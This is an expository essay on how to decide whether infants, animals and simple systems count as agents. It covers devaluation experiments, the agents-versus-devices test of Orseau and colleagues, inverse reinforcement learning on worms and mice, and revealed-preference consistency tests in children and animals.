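### Infants and their mobiles

Two actions may have been too many for the youngest children in the 2008 experiment. Kenward and colleagues therefore taught infants of 14, 19 and 24 months just one action, then made its outcome more attractive to one group while a control group did something unrelated. Jacquey and colleagues report that infants of all three ages learned the action and came to value the outcome more, but only the 24-month-olds then performed the action more often than the control group.

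The two-year-olds passed after training on a single action, but many of the older children in the butterfly experiment had failed. The procedures differ too much for us to know why. Jacquey and colleagues nevertheless conclude that infants become truly capable of goal-directed action only towards the end of their second year.

But infants seem to qualify as agents more than a year earlier under the causal definition. In a common experiment, a ribbon connects a baby's arm or leg to a mobile hanging over the cot, so that moving the limb moves the mobile, and three-month-olds respond by moving more. Tying on the ribbon is an intervention on a mechanism because it changes what the baby's movements do while the ribbon stays on.

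This could be excitement at a moving mobile, which would make a baby kick whether or not the kicks had any effect. Older babies give better evidence that they respond to the effect, because they move the limb that controls the mobile. When Watanabe and Taga connected one arm to a mobile, two-month-olds moved all four limbs more, three-month-olds moved both arms more, and four-month-olds moved only the connected arm more. Excitement could easily explain the two-month-olds' behaviour, but it is hard to see why it would affect only one arm.

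Evidence also comes from an experiment in which three-month-olds practised reaching for an object every day for two weeks. Those whose reaching made the object move touched it significantly more than those whose reaching didn't. The infants behaved differently because their actions had different consequences, which is almost exactly what the causal definition requires.

A simple tendency to repeat whatever came just before something interesting would be enough to produce the kicking in these experiments, so they don't show that a three-month-old pictures the moving mobile and kicks in order to see it. Jacquey and colleagues reserve the term "goal-directed" for infants who can act to bring about an outcome that is not in front of them. The causal definition doesn't require this ability, because it depends only on whether and how behaviour changes.

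### What a failed test can show

A toddler who fails a devaluation test has failed to choose an action based on the current value of an outcome she cannot see. The experiments showed that the younger children had learned the actions and that their preferences had changed, which rules out two explanations for the failure but leaves others.

A child may know which action is better but be unable to hold back the one she has practised. Jacquey and colleagues suggest that goal-directed action may develop in connection with inhibition. Infants also seem to know more than they can use. After learning that two eye movements produced different sounds, 12-month-olds could make the matching movement when they heard each sound, but 7-month-olds could not. Yet the younger infants' pupils widened when they made the wrong one, which suggests that they were surprised.

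Infants who have forgotten what they learned can also seem indifferent to a change in consequences. Infants remember how to work a mobile for about a day at two months and a week at three months. Even after one day, three-month-olds do not apply what they learned if the experimenter has replaced more than two of the mobile's objects. An experiment that tests infants too late, or with unfamiliar equipment, may therefore find no response to changed consequences even in infants who would otherwise have adapted.

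The experimenter may also have devalued the wrong thing. A toddler who touches butterflies because she likes touching them has no reason to stop when she gets bored with a cartoon. Hoch and colleagues found that toddlers walked as much in a room without toys as in one with toys, so children that age may well act for the sake of the action itself. To test for this, an experimenter would have to change what touching feels like or whether the butterfly responds.

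Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If a model of the mouse includes its position but leaves out the cheese, being in the right-hand square will look like its goal. The choice of measurement also matters when studying habits. On an overall measure, rats that learned a sequence of actions over 20 days seemed as goal-directed as rats that learned it over 60 days, but the two groups differed in how devaluation affected the speed at which they started and finished the sequence.

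Passing a test is also logically stronger evidence than failing one. If an agent is a system that would adapt to some change in the effects of its actions, one clear case of adaptation is enough to show that a system is an agent. A failure shows only that the system did not adapt to one change in the time available. The studies by Klossek and Kenward therefore support the claim that children under two rarely use the value of an absent outcome to decide what to do, but they don't show that an 18-month-old is not an agent.

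### How long an agent may take to adapt

Everything so far suggests that whether a child or animal counts as an agent depends on how much time we allow it to adapt. In a post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They propose measuring how fast something adapts by making changes that last for different lengths of time.

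The table compares some of the cases on this basis. The children's entries come from the experiments, and the others are expected results.

| System | Change | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old who could choose between butterflies | One cartoon gets boring | At once, without trying the butterflies again |
| Four-month-old | A ribbon connects one arm to a mobile | During the session, by moving that arm more |
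| Rat with a lever-pressing habit | The food becomes unpleasant | After pressing and getting the unpleasant food |
| Lucerne moth | Bats disappear from the area | Perhaps over many generations |
| Thermostat | The heater starts to cool the room | When someone redesigns it |

If we require agents to adapt to changed consequences without any new experience, we wrongly exclude most toddlers, a rat that presses a lever out of habit, and arguably a man who drives to his old office out of habit. The same individual would then gain and lose agency several times a day, depending on whether they were acting out of habit.

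At the other extreme, Kenton and colleagues also consider the process that created a system. They say that a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it cannot adjust if its heater cools the room instead of warming it, but that a thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do. By this reasoning, the moth together with natural selection might be an agent. But a bottle cap together with its manufacturer presumably would be too, because the manufacturer would make a bigger cap for a bigger bottle, and that seems to be a fact about the manufacturer rather than the cap.

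A sensible middle course is to ask whether the system adapts by learning within its own lifetime. Kenton and colleagues draw a similar line in reinforcement learning, a way of training a computer program by rewarding it. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects. The finished policy generally doesn't count, because it no longer changes. An animal contains both the learning process and the policy it produces. A rat's habit may stay fixed for an afternoon, like a finished policy, but the rat can still learn, and its pressing will eventually fade if the lever stops delivering food.

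This rule counts the toddler, the four-month-old and the rat as agents. But it is an addition to the definition, and it is unclear whether simpler animals meet it. MacDermott and colleagues rank a fish as less agentic than a human and more agentic than a thermostat, but only as an illustration, and they cite no experiment. To test a fish, one could train it to swim through one hoop for worms and another for shrimps, feed it worms until it was full, and see which hoop it chose when neither brought any food.

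One could test the lucerne moth in a chamber where turning away from a bat's call made the call louder and turning towards it made the call fade. A moth that learned to fly towards the sound would pass. If it kept turning away, it would fail, but it would still be doing what has usually kept moths alive. The causal definition leaves open whether that makes escape the moth's own goal.

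## Do goals explain their behaviour better than reactions do?

The moth experiment would need a special chamber, and it would be easier just to watch the moth. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test of agency that needs only a record of what a system has perceived and done. An observer compares how well goals and direct reactions predict that record, and uses the comparison to work out how likely the system is to be an agent.

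The test is a formal version of Dennett's contrast between the intentional and physical stances. Describing a system as a device means mapping its inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". Describing it as an agent means naming a goal and working out what the system would do to achieve it. Orseau and colleagues hold that every physical system can be described either way, so the question is which description explains its behaviour better.

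### How the test works

Call the system's inputs so far x and its outputs y. Any particular device d gives those outputs some probability, d(y|x). The observer doesn't know which device the system might be, so she averages over all of them, giving each a weight w_d for how plausible it seemed at the outset:

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x).

This mixture of devices is high if some fairly plausible set of reactions would probably have produced the behaviour.

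Goals require an extra step, because knowing what a system wants is not yet knowing what it will do. For each utility function u, the observer works out which actions would serve it best. She then assumes that the system takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Programmers call this an epsilon-greedy policy. If ε is 0.1, a child heading for the biscuit tin takes a good step nine times out of ten. The observer can average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so she needn't know beforehand how careless the child is. If π_u is the resulting policy for goal u, the mixture of goals is

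M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x).

Orseau and colleagues give agents and devices equal odds at the start. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y|x) / (M_g(y|x) + M_d(y|x)).

Suppose a mouse takes ten steps to the right along a corridor. At each step it can move in any of four directions, and it might be heading for any of four places, A, B, C or D. Every step it takes is the only good move for reaching A and a bad move for reaching the others. Under the formulas from Orseau and colleagues' experiments, these ten steps have a probability of about 1/44 under the mixture of goals and 1/286 under the mixture of devices. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore about 0.87.

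Reactions explain the mouse's behaviour less well here because nothing about an empty corridor suggests going right. An observer who assumes the mouse only reacts has to learn from its first few steps that it goes right. That observer also has to learn something new each time the mouse meets a different kind of obstacle, while one who assumes it has a goal already knows the direction of each place it might be heading for.

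### Circles, detours and random moves

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were its possible goals. A device could react only to what was directly in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, devices that always make the same move in the same situation. The test also allows for devices that sometimes make a different move.

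The table gives each path's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to the path. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means that one mixture assigned the path about 2.7 times as much probability as the other.

| Path | Devices | Goals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
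| Taking 66 steps to a balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Probably a device |

A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, because a rule for turning at walls predicts its path better than the goal of reaching any of the balloons does.

The detour is the most encouraging result for toddlers. The triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed, yet its path was nearly 100,000 times as probable under the mixture of goals as under the mixture of devices. For the straight path, the ratio was only about 940. The balloon at the end of the detour was hard to reach, so even a clumsy route there was strong evidence of a goal. A child who takes a clumsy route around the furniture to a biscuit tin can therefore pass easily, even though her route is far from optimal.

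If a child runs round and round the kitchen table for fun, goals probably do not explain her behaviour better than reactions do. An observer could predict her movements from a few reactions, and nothing on the observer's list of possible goals would explain them. The observer could add "run round the table" to the list, but it is then unclear which goals an observer may add.

Random movement exposes a different weakness. The test gave the random triangle a 92% chance of being a device, but reactions did not really explain its path. Simply giving each of the four moves a probability of one in four would have scored 138.63, better than either mixture. The test assumes that one of the two mixtures must account for the behaviour, so a system that neither can predict still gets a verdict. (Maximum entropy goal-directedness, a later measure, compares goals with random choice instead.)

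The goal that explains a movement may also not belong to the thing that moves. The experimenter can dictate every move the triangle makes, so the triangle that went straight to the balloon need not have had a goal of its own. A test based only on behaviour can at best show that some goal explains the movement, so it cannot distinguish Frankfurt's walking spider from the one whose legs a child is moving with strings.

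### Why a goal has to be simple

If the observer could add any goal she liked, she could explain every path perfectly. She could say that the circling triangle's goal was to make exactly those 25 moves in that order. To prevent this, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to goals and devices that take longer to describe. In the most general version, a goal or device with a description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so 20 extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. The goal of making exactly those 25 moves takes as long to state as the moves themselves, so it explains nothing.

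A goal helps explain behaviour only if it is shorter to state than the reactions it replaces. Kosoy has proposed a measure of goal-directedness that also accounts for the complexity of the goal. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, finds the same idea in Dennett, for whom beliefs and desires are patterns that predict behaviour unusually well for how simple they are. By this test, a goal doesn't help explain the behaviour of Dennett's lectern, because "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any description of what the lectern wants.

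Orseau and colleagues give three informal examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" is about as long as the reaction "if the room is too cold, start heating". The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play well without looking ahead, so it only reacts to the position on the board. But describing those reactions would take an enormous list of numbers, whereas its goal is just to win at Go.

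A dog resembles the network more than the thermostat. Nobody could list every movement it makes to get past chairs and doors, but "it wants to get to its water bowl" covers most of them. The lucerne moth may be closer to the thermostat, because the goal "avoid bats" is not much shorter than a description of its reactions, "turn away from faint calls and tumble at loud ones".

However, the general version has a technical problem. It counts every program a computer could run as a device, including one that works out the best action for a given goal. An observer can therefore describe any agent as a device by adding this program to the agent's goal. Because the program has a fixed length, the evidence that something is an agent can only grow up to a certain point, no matter how long she watches.

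Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising devices for the time they take to compute their outputs, which would count against a device that did a lot of planning. But they don't penalise the time the observer takes to work out an agent's best actions, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals, though it is hard to see why doubling should be exactly right. They say the resulting probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Two observers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a moth is an agent, though probably not about whether a dog is.

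Kenton and colleagues object that the test works poorly when a system has only a few possible behaviours. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses between left and right. "It goes right" is already about as short as a description can be, so "it wants the cheese" cannot improve on it, even if the mouse does want the cheese. Many experiments on animals and children also offer only two options, such as two levers or two butterflies, and repeating the trial doesn't help if the animal or child does the same thing every time.

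They also object that the test considers only what a system actually does, so it might count their pipe-blocking rock as an agent. This seems less serious for the rock, which is very easy to describe as a device, than for animals that live in stable surroundings, where a fixed set of reactions and a real goal may lead to the same behaviour for years. To tell which of the two explains an animal's behaviour, the observer has to see it in a situation where they would lead to different behaviour.

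### The wasp and the cricket

A famous story about *Sphex*, a digger wasp, describes such a situation. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again without it. In the version that the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, this happened forty times in a row, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in.

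The writer Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is really mechanical, and Dennett retold or referred to the wasp's story for 30 years. The test of Orseau and colleagues shows why the story seems such strong evidence against her having a goal. Before anyone moves the cricket, the goal of stocking the nest and a chain of reactions predict much the same movements. Afterwards, a wasp that wanted to stock the nest should sooner or later skip the check, while a chain of reactions would send her inside every time.

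The test's tolerance for mistakes would not help much. An epsilon-greedy policy makes its mistakes at random, with every wrong action equally likely. If a wasp makes the same mistake whenever she is in the same situation, the mixture of devices soon learns to predict it. Forty identical checks would therefore be strong evidence for reactions over goals. The same is true of a rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit.

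However, the story misreports the evidence. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who described the forty repetitions in 1879. Fabre also tried the experiment on a second colony of the same species. After two or three repetitions, a wasp in that colony seized the cricket and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours learned to do the same, some sooner than others. A third group behaved like the first, and Fabre decided that the flexible wasps were exceptions.

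The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the experiment with a related wasp that hunts grasshoppers. The fifth time they moved her prey on the first day, she dragged it straight inside. On the next day she did so after they had moved it four times, and on the last day after she had gone back inside seven times. Wooldridge seems to have taken the story from a popular biology book by H. G. Wells and two co-authors, but he left out the Peckhams' result, which the book mentions immediately after Fabre's.

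Later studies found both persistence and flexibility. *Ammophila adriaansei* wasps repeated themselves up to 20 times before breaking the pattern, but *Ammophila sabulosa* wasps did so only three or four times. In a systematic test of 31 wasps, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann put the prey in up to 15 different places. Twelve wasps went back inside all 15 times, ten broke the pattern and pulled the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons.

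Many wasps do keep repeating the visit for at least 15 rounds, so not all wasps are clever about it. But the repeated visits may be less pointless than they look. Some wasps go inside to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, they have to learn to turn round somewhere else. Brockmann thought that going back inside was almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards. If she is right, the goal of getting the prey in without jamming the burrow predicts some of the repetition that seemed to be evidence against a goal.

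One wasp faced a natural version of the experiment because she had dug her burrow on a steep sandy slope, and her caterpillar kept sliding away. After six failures, she took hold of it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the entrance, and held it back with her legs while she turned round. Someone could add this manoeuvre to a list of the wasp's reactions, but only after seeing it.

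The wasps' ordinary work may be better evidence. *Ammophila adriaansei* looks after several nests at once. She visits a nest without food, then brings an amount that depends on how big the larva is and how many caterpillars are left. The ethologist Gerard Baerends showed this by replacing nests with plaster ones whose contents he could change. What the wasp found on an inspection still affected her deliveries later that day and the day after. The goal "keep each larva fed" describes all this briefly. A description in terms of reactions would need separate entries for different nests, larvae and stocks of food, plus a record of what she found at each visit. Baerends himself tended to see insect behaviour as fixed, and nobody has calculated the lengths of the two descriptions, but the goal seems to explain the same behaviour more briefly.

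Keijzer suggests that people keep telling the *Sphex* story partly because it triggers our instinct for telling agents from other things. In another experiment, moving shapes that usually looked alive no longer did when viewers could start the display themselves. The wasp may also start to seem like a machine because the experimenter can apparently control her. If that is why she seems like one, we should be wary of the intuition that she is not an agent, since we don't conclude that a toddler is a mechanism when a parent can make the child fetch the same thrown spoon again and again.

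### Inferring rewards from worms and mice

Researchers often infer an animal's goals with inverse reinforcement learning, which works back from behaviour to the rewards that would make it sensible. Orseau and colleagues use it for their mixture of goals. But the technique will find rewards for almost anything, so it supports the claim that an animal is an agent only if those rewards predict the animal's behaviour better than a model without goals does.

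Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the technique to the tiny worm *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20°C, with or without food, then put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. Well-fed worms gathered near 20°C, and starved worms avoided it. The inferred values suggest that fed worms took account of both the temperature and how fast it was changing. They favoured getting warmer below 20°C and cooler above it. Starved worms seemed to use only the temperature.

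To test whether these patterns were due to chance, Yamaguchi and colleagues shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times and analysed them again. The patterns in the real data were much stronger (p < 0.001). This makes it very unlikely that the worms were wandering at random, but it doesn't show that goals predict their movements better than reactions do. Yamaguchi and colleagues liken the fed worms' strategy to proportional-derivative control, in which a controller responds to how far a quantity is from its target and how fast it is changing. Some temperature controllers work this way, so the worm may be as borderline a case as the thermostat.

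Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, used models without goals. They gave 20 mice, one at a time, access for seven hours to a dark maze with 63 junctions and 64 dead ends. For the ten thirsty mice, one dead end supplied water. After about ten drinks, these mice could usually find their way from the entrance to the water, which took six correct three-way choices. When the experimenters turned the maze 180 degrees, three of the four mice they tested went first to the correct place, so they were probably not just following a scent trail on the floor.

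The mice also learned to reach the water directly from distant parts of the maze. A goal should explain this kind of behaviour much better than a list of reactions does. A full list must give one of three directions at each of 63 junctions, which takes about 100 bits, although someone who noticed the maze's regular layout could shorten it. The instruction "go to the water" is even shorter, if the observer has a map.

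However, the thirsty mice spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, and much of that looks more like reaction. They tended to keep going rather than turn back, and to alternate left and right turns. Rosenberg and colleagues simulated mice with only four turning biases of this kind, and the simulated mice found new dead ends about 87% as efficiently as the real ones. Models that used the last few locations predicted the next turn better than the four biases did, but still left 1.24 bits of uncertainty at each junction, compared with 1.59 for a blind guess among three directions.

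None of this rules out a goal. Avoiding turning back would help a mouse that wanted to survey the whole maze. The mice searched about twice as efficiently as a random walker, though only about half as efficiently as an ideal explorer. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the animals find patrolling rewarding in itself. They also counted only direct runs as trips to the water or the exit, so they classed a mouse that took a wrong turn on its way to a drink as "exploring" until it got back on course. They did not compare their models with ones that assumed a goal.

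In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) inferred rewards from the same thirsty mice and found three patterns, which they interpreted as seeking water, going home and exploring. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) found the same three patterns and predicted the mice's movements more accurately. But on the maze data, both studies compared their models only with others that inferred rewards, so the results can help us decide which goals the mice had only if we already accept that they had some.

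Ke and colleagues compared models with and without goals when they studied mice wandering around an empty arena. Another program had already divided the animals' behaviour into short units, such as grooming, sniffing and running, and the researchers kept the nine most common. They fitted the models to 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. All four versions of their reward model predicted the next unit better than two models without goals, which learned the sequences directly.

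This is weaker evidence for goals than it looks, because the "rewards" were for moving from one unit of behaviour to another, such as from running to sniffing. A table of rewards for moving from each of nine units to each of nine others is about as long as a table of how often each move happens, so it doesn't replace a long list of reactions with a short goal. It would also be odd to say that a mouse runs in order to sniff just because sniffing often comes next.

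A better comparison would fit both mixtures to the thirsty mice in the maze, with water, home and unexplored dead ends as the possible goals. It would have to include the wrong turns on the way to the water, because an agent and a device should differ most there. Rosenberg and colleagues have published their data and invited others to predict the mice's behaviour more accurately.

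## Do their choices fit one utility function?

Anyone who infers rewards from an animal's behaviour must assume that its choices are consistent enough for one set of rewards to fit them all. Economists can test that assumption. The result matters for agency because, on the strictest formal definition, a system is an agent only if its choices maximise a single utility function.

The simplest requirement is transitivity. A child who picks an apple over a banana, and a banana over a cherry, should also pick an apple over a cherry. If she picks the cherry instead, and has a real preference each time, then no utility function fits, because the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana than the cherry, and the cherry than the apple.

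### Why an agent should be consistent

People usually demand consistency because others can exploit a chooser who lacks it. *What Does It Mean to Choose Rationally?* (2020) points out that an adult could decide which fruit this child eats just by changing the order of the questions. If he first offers her a banana or a cherry, she takes the banana, then swaps it for an apple. If he first offers an apple or a banana, she takes the apple, then swaps it for a cherry.

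He could also charge her for each swap. Suppose she has an apple and will pay one sticker to trade a fruit for one she prefers. He swaps her apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana, and the banana for an apple. She now has the same fruit as before and three fewer stickers, and he can start again. Economists call such a person a money pump. Coherence arguments use cases like this to conclude that a rational agent's choices must fit a utility function.

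A child whose preferences form a loop can lose out through a series of swaps, but it doesn't follow that she is not an agent. She can lose out only because she wants fruit and stickers, and nobody can exploit a stone, which wants nothing. A real child might also refuse the third swap, and few animals ever meet anyone who offers them such trades, so a loop may do them very little harm.

### Two shops

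Economists usually test more than single items. Suppose a child has six coins to spend in each of two shops that sell biscuits and grapes. In one shop a biscuit costs one coin and a grape costs two. In the other the prices are the other way round. If she has to spend all six coins, these are her options:

| Shop | Options | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap biscuits | 6 biscuits; 4 biscuits and 1 grape; 2 biscuits and 2 grapes; 3 grapes | 3 grapes |
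| Cheap grapes | 6 grapes; 1 biscuit and 4 grapes; 2 biscuits and 2 grapes; 3 biscuits | 3 biscuits |

In the first shop she could have had 4 biscuits and a grape, so she apparently likes 3 grapes at least as much as that. If she always prefers more food to less, she likes 4 biscuits and a grape better than 3 biscuits. She must therefore prefer 3 grapes to 3 biscuits. In the second shop she turned down 1 biscuit and 4 grapes, which beats 3 grapes, so she must prefer 3 biscuits to 3 grapes. If u is her utility function, then

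u(3 grapes) ≥ u(4 biscuits, 1 grape) > u(3 biscuits) ≥ u(1 biscuit, 4 grapes) > u(3 grapes),

which is impossible.

She has broken the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Suppose a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that they prefer one bundle of goods, A, to another, B. They break GARP if they ever choose B when they could have had at least as much of every good as in A and more of at least one. The economist Sidney Afriat and others proved that choices fit some utility function that rises with the amount of each good if and only if they satisfy GARP.

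The contradiction depends on the assumption that more is better. Without that assumption, a utility function that gives 1 to exactly 3 grapes, 1 to exactly 3 biscuits and 0 to everything else would fit both choices, since neither shop's list includes both of those bundles. An economist would still dismiss that function as absurd.

### Children choosing snacks

*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) tested 31 children aged about 7, 42 aged about 11, and 55 undergraduates. Each participant got 11 menus, each listing three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice, and circled their favourite combination on each menu. They had 30 seconds per menu, then a second pass to change their answers. At the end, the experimenters picked one menu and gave the participant what they had circled on it, so participants had a reason to choose honestly on every menu.

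On average, 4.3 of the 7-year-olds' 11 choices conflicted with another of their choices. The average was 2.1 for the 11-year-olds and 2.0 for the undergraduates, which is not a significant difference. Simulated participants who chose at random averaged 8.9, or 8.3 if they picked each option as often as the real participants had. So even the 7-year-olds chose far more consistently than chance, although most of them contradicted themselves at least once.

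Harbaugh and colleagues had first tried the test on graduate students and academics in economics. Most of them took only crisps or only juice, explaining that this would guarantee consistent choices. They cared more about avoiding an embarrassing inconsistency than about getting the snacks they liked. People can therefore pass the test by ignoring what they want to eat, even though it is meant to show whether they pursue what they want.

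A later experiment found a bigger gap between children and adults. Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (*Are the smart kids more rational?*, 2012) gave 100 children aged 5 to 12 nine menus, each with seven combinations of grapes, mandarins and biscuits. The table shows how many participants in each experiment had no violations, and how many random choosers would have had none.

| Experiment | Group | No violations | Random choosers |
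|---|---|---|---|
| Harbaugh and colleagues, two goods | About 7 years old | 26% | 2% |
| | About 11 years old | 62% | 2% |
| | Undergraduates | 65% | 2% |
| Bruyneel and colleagues, three goods | Kindergarten | 31% | 13% |
| | Third grade | 48% | 13% |
| | Sixth grade | 53% | 13% |

In a similar experiment with three goods, 92% of undergraduates had no violations, a much higher share than among the sixth-graders. Bruyneel and colleagues suggest that a third food makes choosing harder, especially for younger children. *Consistency in Simple vs. Complex Choices over the Life Cycle* similarly reports that older adults were about as consistent as younger adults with two goods but less consistent with three. Few people would conclude from this that older adults stop being agents when they have to choose among three goods.

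Among children with similar mathematical ability, those with better language skills made less consistent choices. In *Verbal Aptitude Hurts Children's Economic Decision Making Accuracy*, Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2020) attribute this to children with weaker verbal skills relying more on a simple rule of taking the option with many pieces of food. Always taking the most pieces is consistent because it maximises a utility function that gives one point per piece, so this cruder way of choosing made some children look more like ideal agents.

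In *The development of consistent decision-making across economic domains*, Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) found similar results with toys. Children aged 5 to 11 chose between pairs of toys, pairs of lotteries, and pairs of ways to share with another child. Many 5-year-olds had loops in their choices between toys, while 11-year-olds had almost none. Neither the children's reasoning about transitivity nor their control of attention could fully explain the improvement. The children also seemed to be learning what they liked. With toys, they learned both their most and least favourite options, but they mainly learned their most favourite when sharing and their least favourite with lotteries.

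### Rats, monkeys and worms

Kagel and colleagues ran a simpler test on rats and pigeons, which typically earned food by pressing levers. The experimenters reduced the amount of one food earned per press, but allowed enough presses for the animal to go on eating exactly as before. If an animal then ate more of that food, its choices would be inconsistent, because it could have chosen its new combination of foods earlier and did not. According to Harbaugh and colleagues, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons ate less of that food, which is consistent. However, this is a much easier test than 11 overlapping menus, and the amounts per press stayed the same for about two weeks at a time, during which an animal's tastes could change.

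Capuchin monkeys also respond to prices. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos gave them tokens to spend on food and found that they bought more of a food when it became cheaper. In *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, none of seven monkeys significantly preferred either of two brands until the experimenters made one cheaper. Six then chose the cheaper brand at least 94% of the time, and the seventh chose it 70% of the time. A utility maximiser would do this, but so would any animal that had learned which option gave it more food per token.

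When outcomes are uncertain, decision theorists also require an agent to maximise expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Under the independence axiom, which follows from this requirement, a monkey that prefers juice to water should also prefer a 10% chance of juice to a 10% chance of water, if the gambles are otherwise the same. *Risky choice* reports that three rhesus monkeys, over thousands of choices between gambles, seldom violated the axiom by reversing a preference. But the strength of their preferences often changed when it should have stayed the same, about as much as in humans. *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* (Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) also found the two species' choices comparable. A definition of agency that excluded monkeys for breaking this axiom would therefore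 exclude humans too.

The worm *C. elegans*, with only 302 neurons, apparently does better than any of them. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) held worms one at a time between two streams of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, and counted how often they swallowed from each. Diluting a food worked like raising its price, because the worm had to swallow more often to get the same amount. Across seven combinations of dilutions, the worms' average choices never violated GARP. Katzen and colleagues calculated that worms would also pass on Harbaugh's 11 menus at least 98% of the time, whereas only 26% of the 7-year-olds passed.

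The comparison is unfair to the children. Each worm faced only one combination of prices, so no worm could contradict itself. Averaging over many worms also hides individual mistakes, and random choices would have passed the seven-price test 87% of the time. Even if each worm is consistent, it may not be comparing meals. It finds the better food by bending its head further towards the side where the smell is getting stronger, which looks more like a reaction than a decision.

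The same species does make some inconsistent choices between smells. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues tested worms on every pairing of 28 options, most of them attractive smells or salts at various strengths. Worms usually preferred whichever option attracted them more on its own. But they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Complete loops like this made up only 3% of the 243 sets of three different substances that the researchers could classify with confidence.

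A group's preferences can form a loop even if no member's do. For example, voters with different but consistent opinions can collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To check whether this explained the worms' loop, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most now chose diacetyl, so the loop did not come from a lasting difference in taste between individuals.

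Insects' choices can form loops too. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes honeybees that chose intransitively among artificial flowers differing in height and in the strength of their sugar solution. It also describes wasps that first chose where to feed mainly by the amount of food and later mainly by its location. An animal that weights features differently from one choice to the next can easily make choices that form a loop.

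### When a contradiction may be hunger

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, imagine a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences changed because she became less hungry, so nobody would call her irrational. They suspect that many apparent contradictions in animals' choices have the same explanation.

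In one experiment, some grey jays, which store food, repeatedly chose between one raisin and three, with both options half a metre inside a tube. Others chose between two tubes with one raisin each. All the jays then had to choose between one raisin 30 cm inside a tube and three raisins 70 cm inside, where a bird is presumably in more danger. The jays that had seen only single raisins were more willing to go further in for three. If a jay gave each option a fixed value, its earlier choices should have made no difference. But the jays that had seen only single raisins may have needed the food more, because they had collected about 25 raisins on average, while the others had collected about 62.

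Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested this kind of explanation on starlings. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Their training also included one of two decoys, each a worse option than either meal. A decoy should not affect how a consistent chooser ranks the two meals. However, one decoy left the birds better fed than the other, and feeding starlings extra without a decoy was enough to change how strongly they preferred the larger meal (p = 0.008). In six birds whose food intake varied with the decoy, preferences seemed to shift in the same way (p = 0.06). Six others received extra food to make up the difference, and the researchers found no shift in their preferences (p = 0.68).

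Six birds are too few to show that decoys never have an effect independent of hunger, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every case. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* lists reports of decoy effects in slime moulds, hummingbirds, honeybees and dogs. But the starlings show that an animal can look inconsistent because the experimenter has overlooked something that matters to it.

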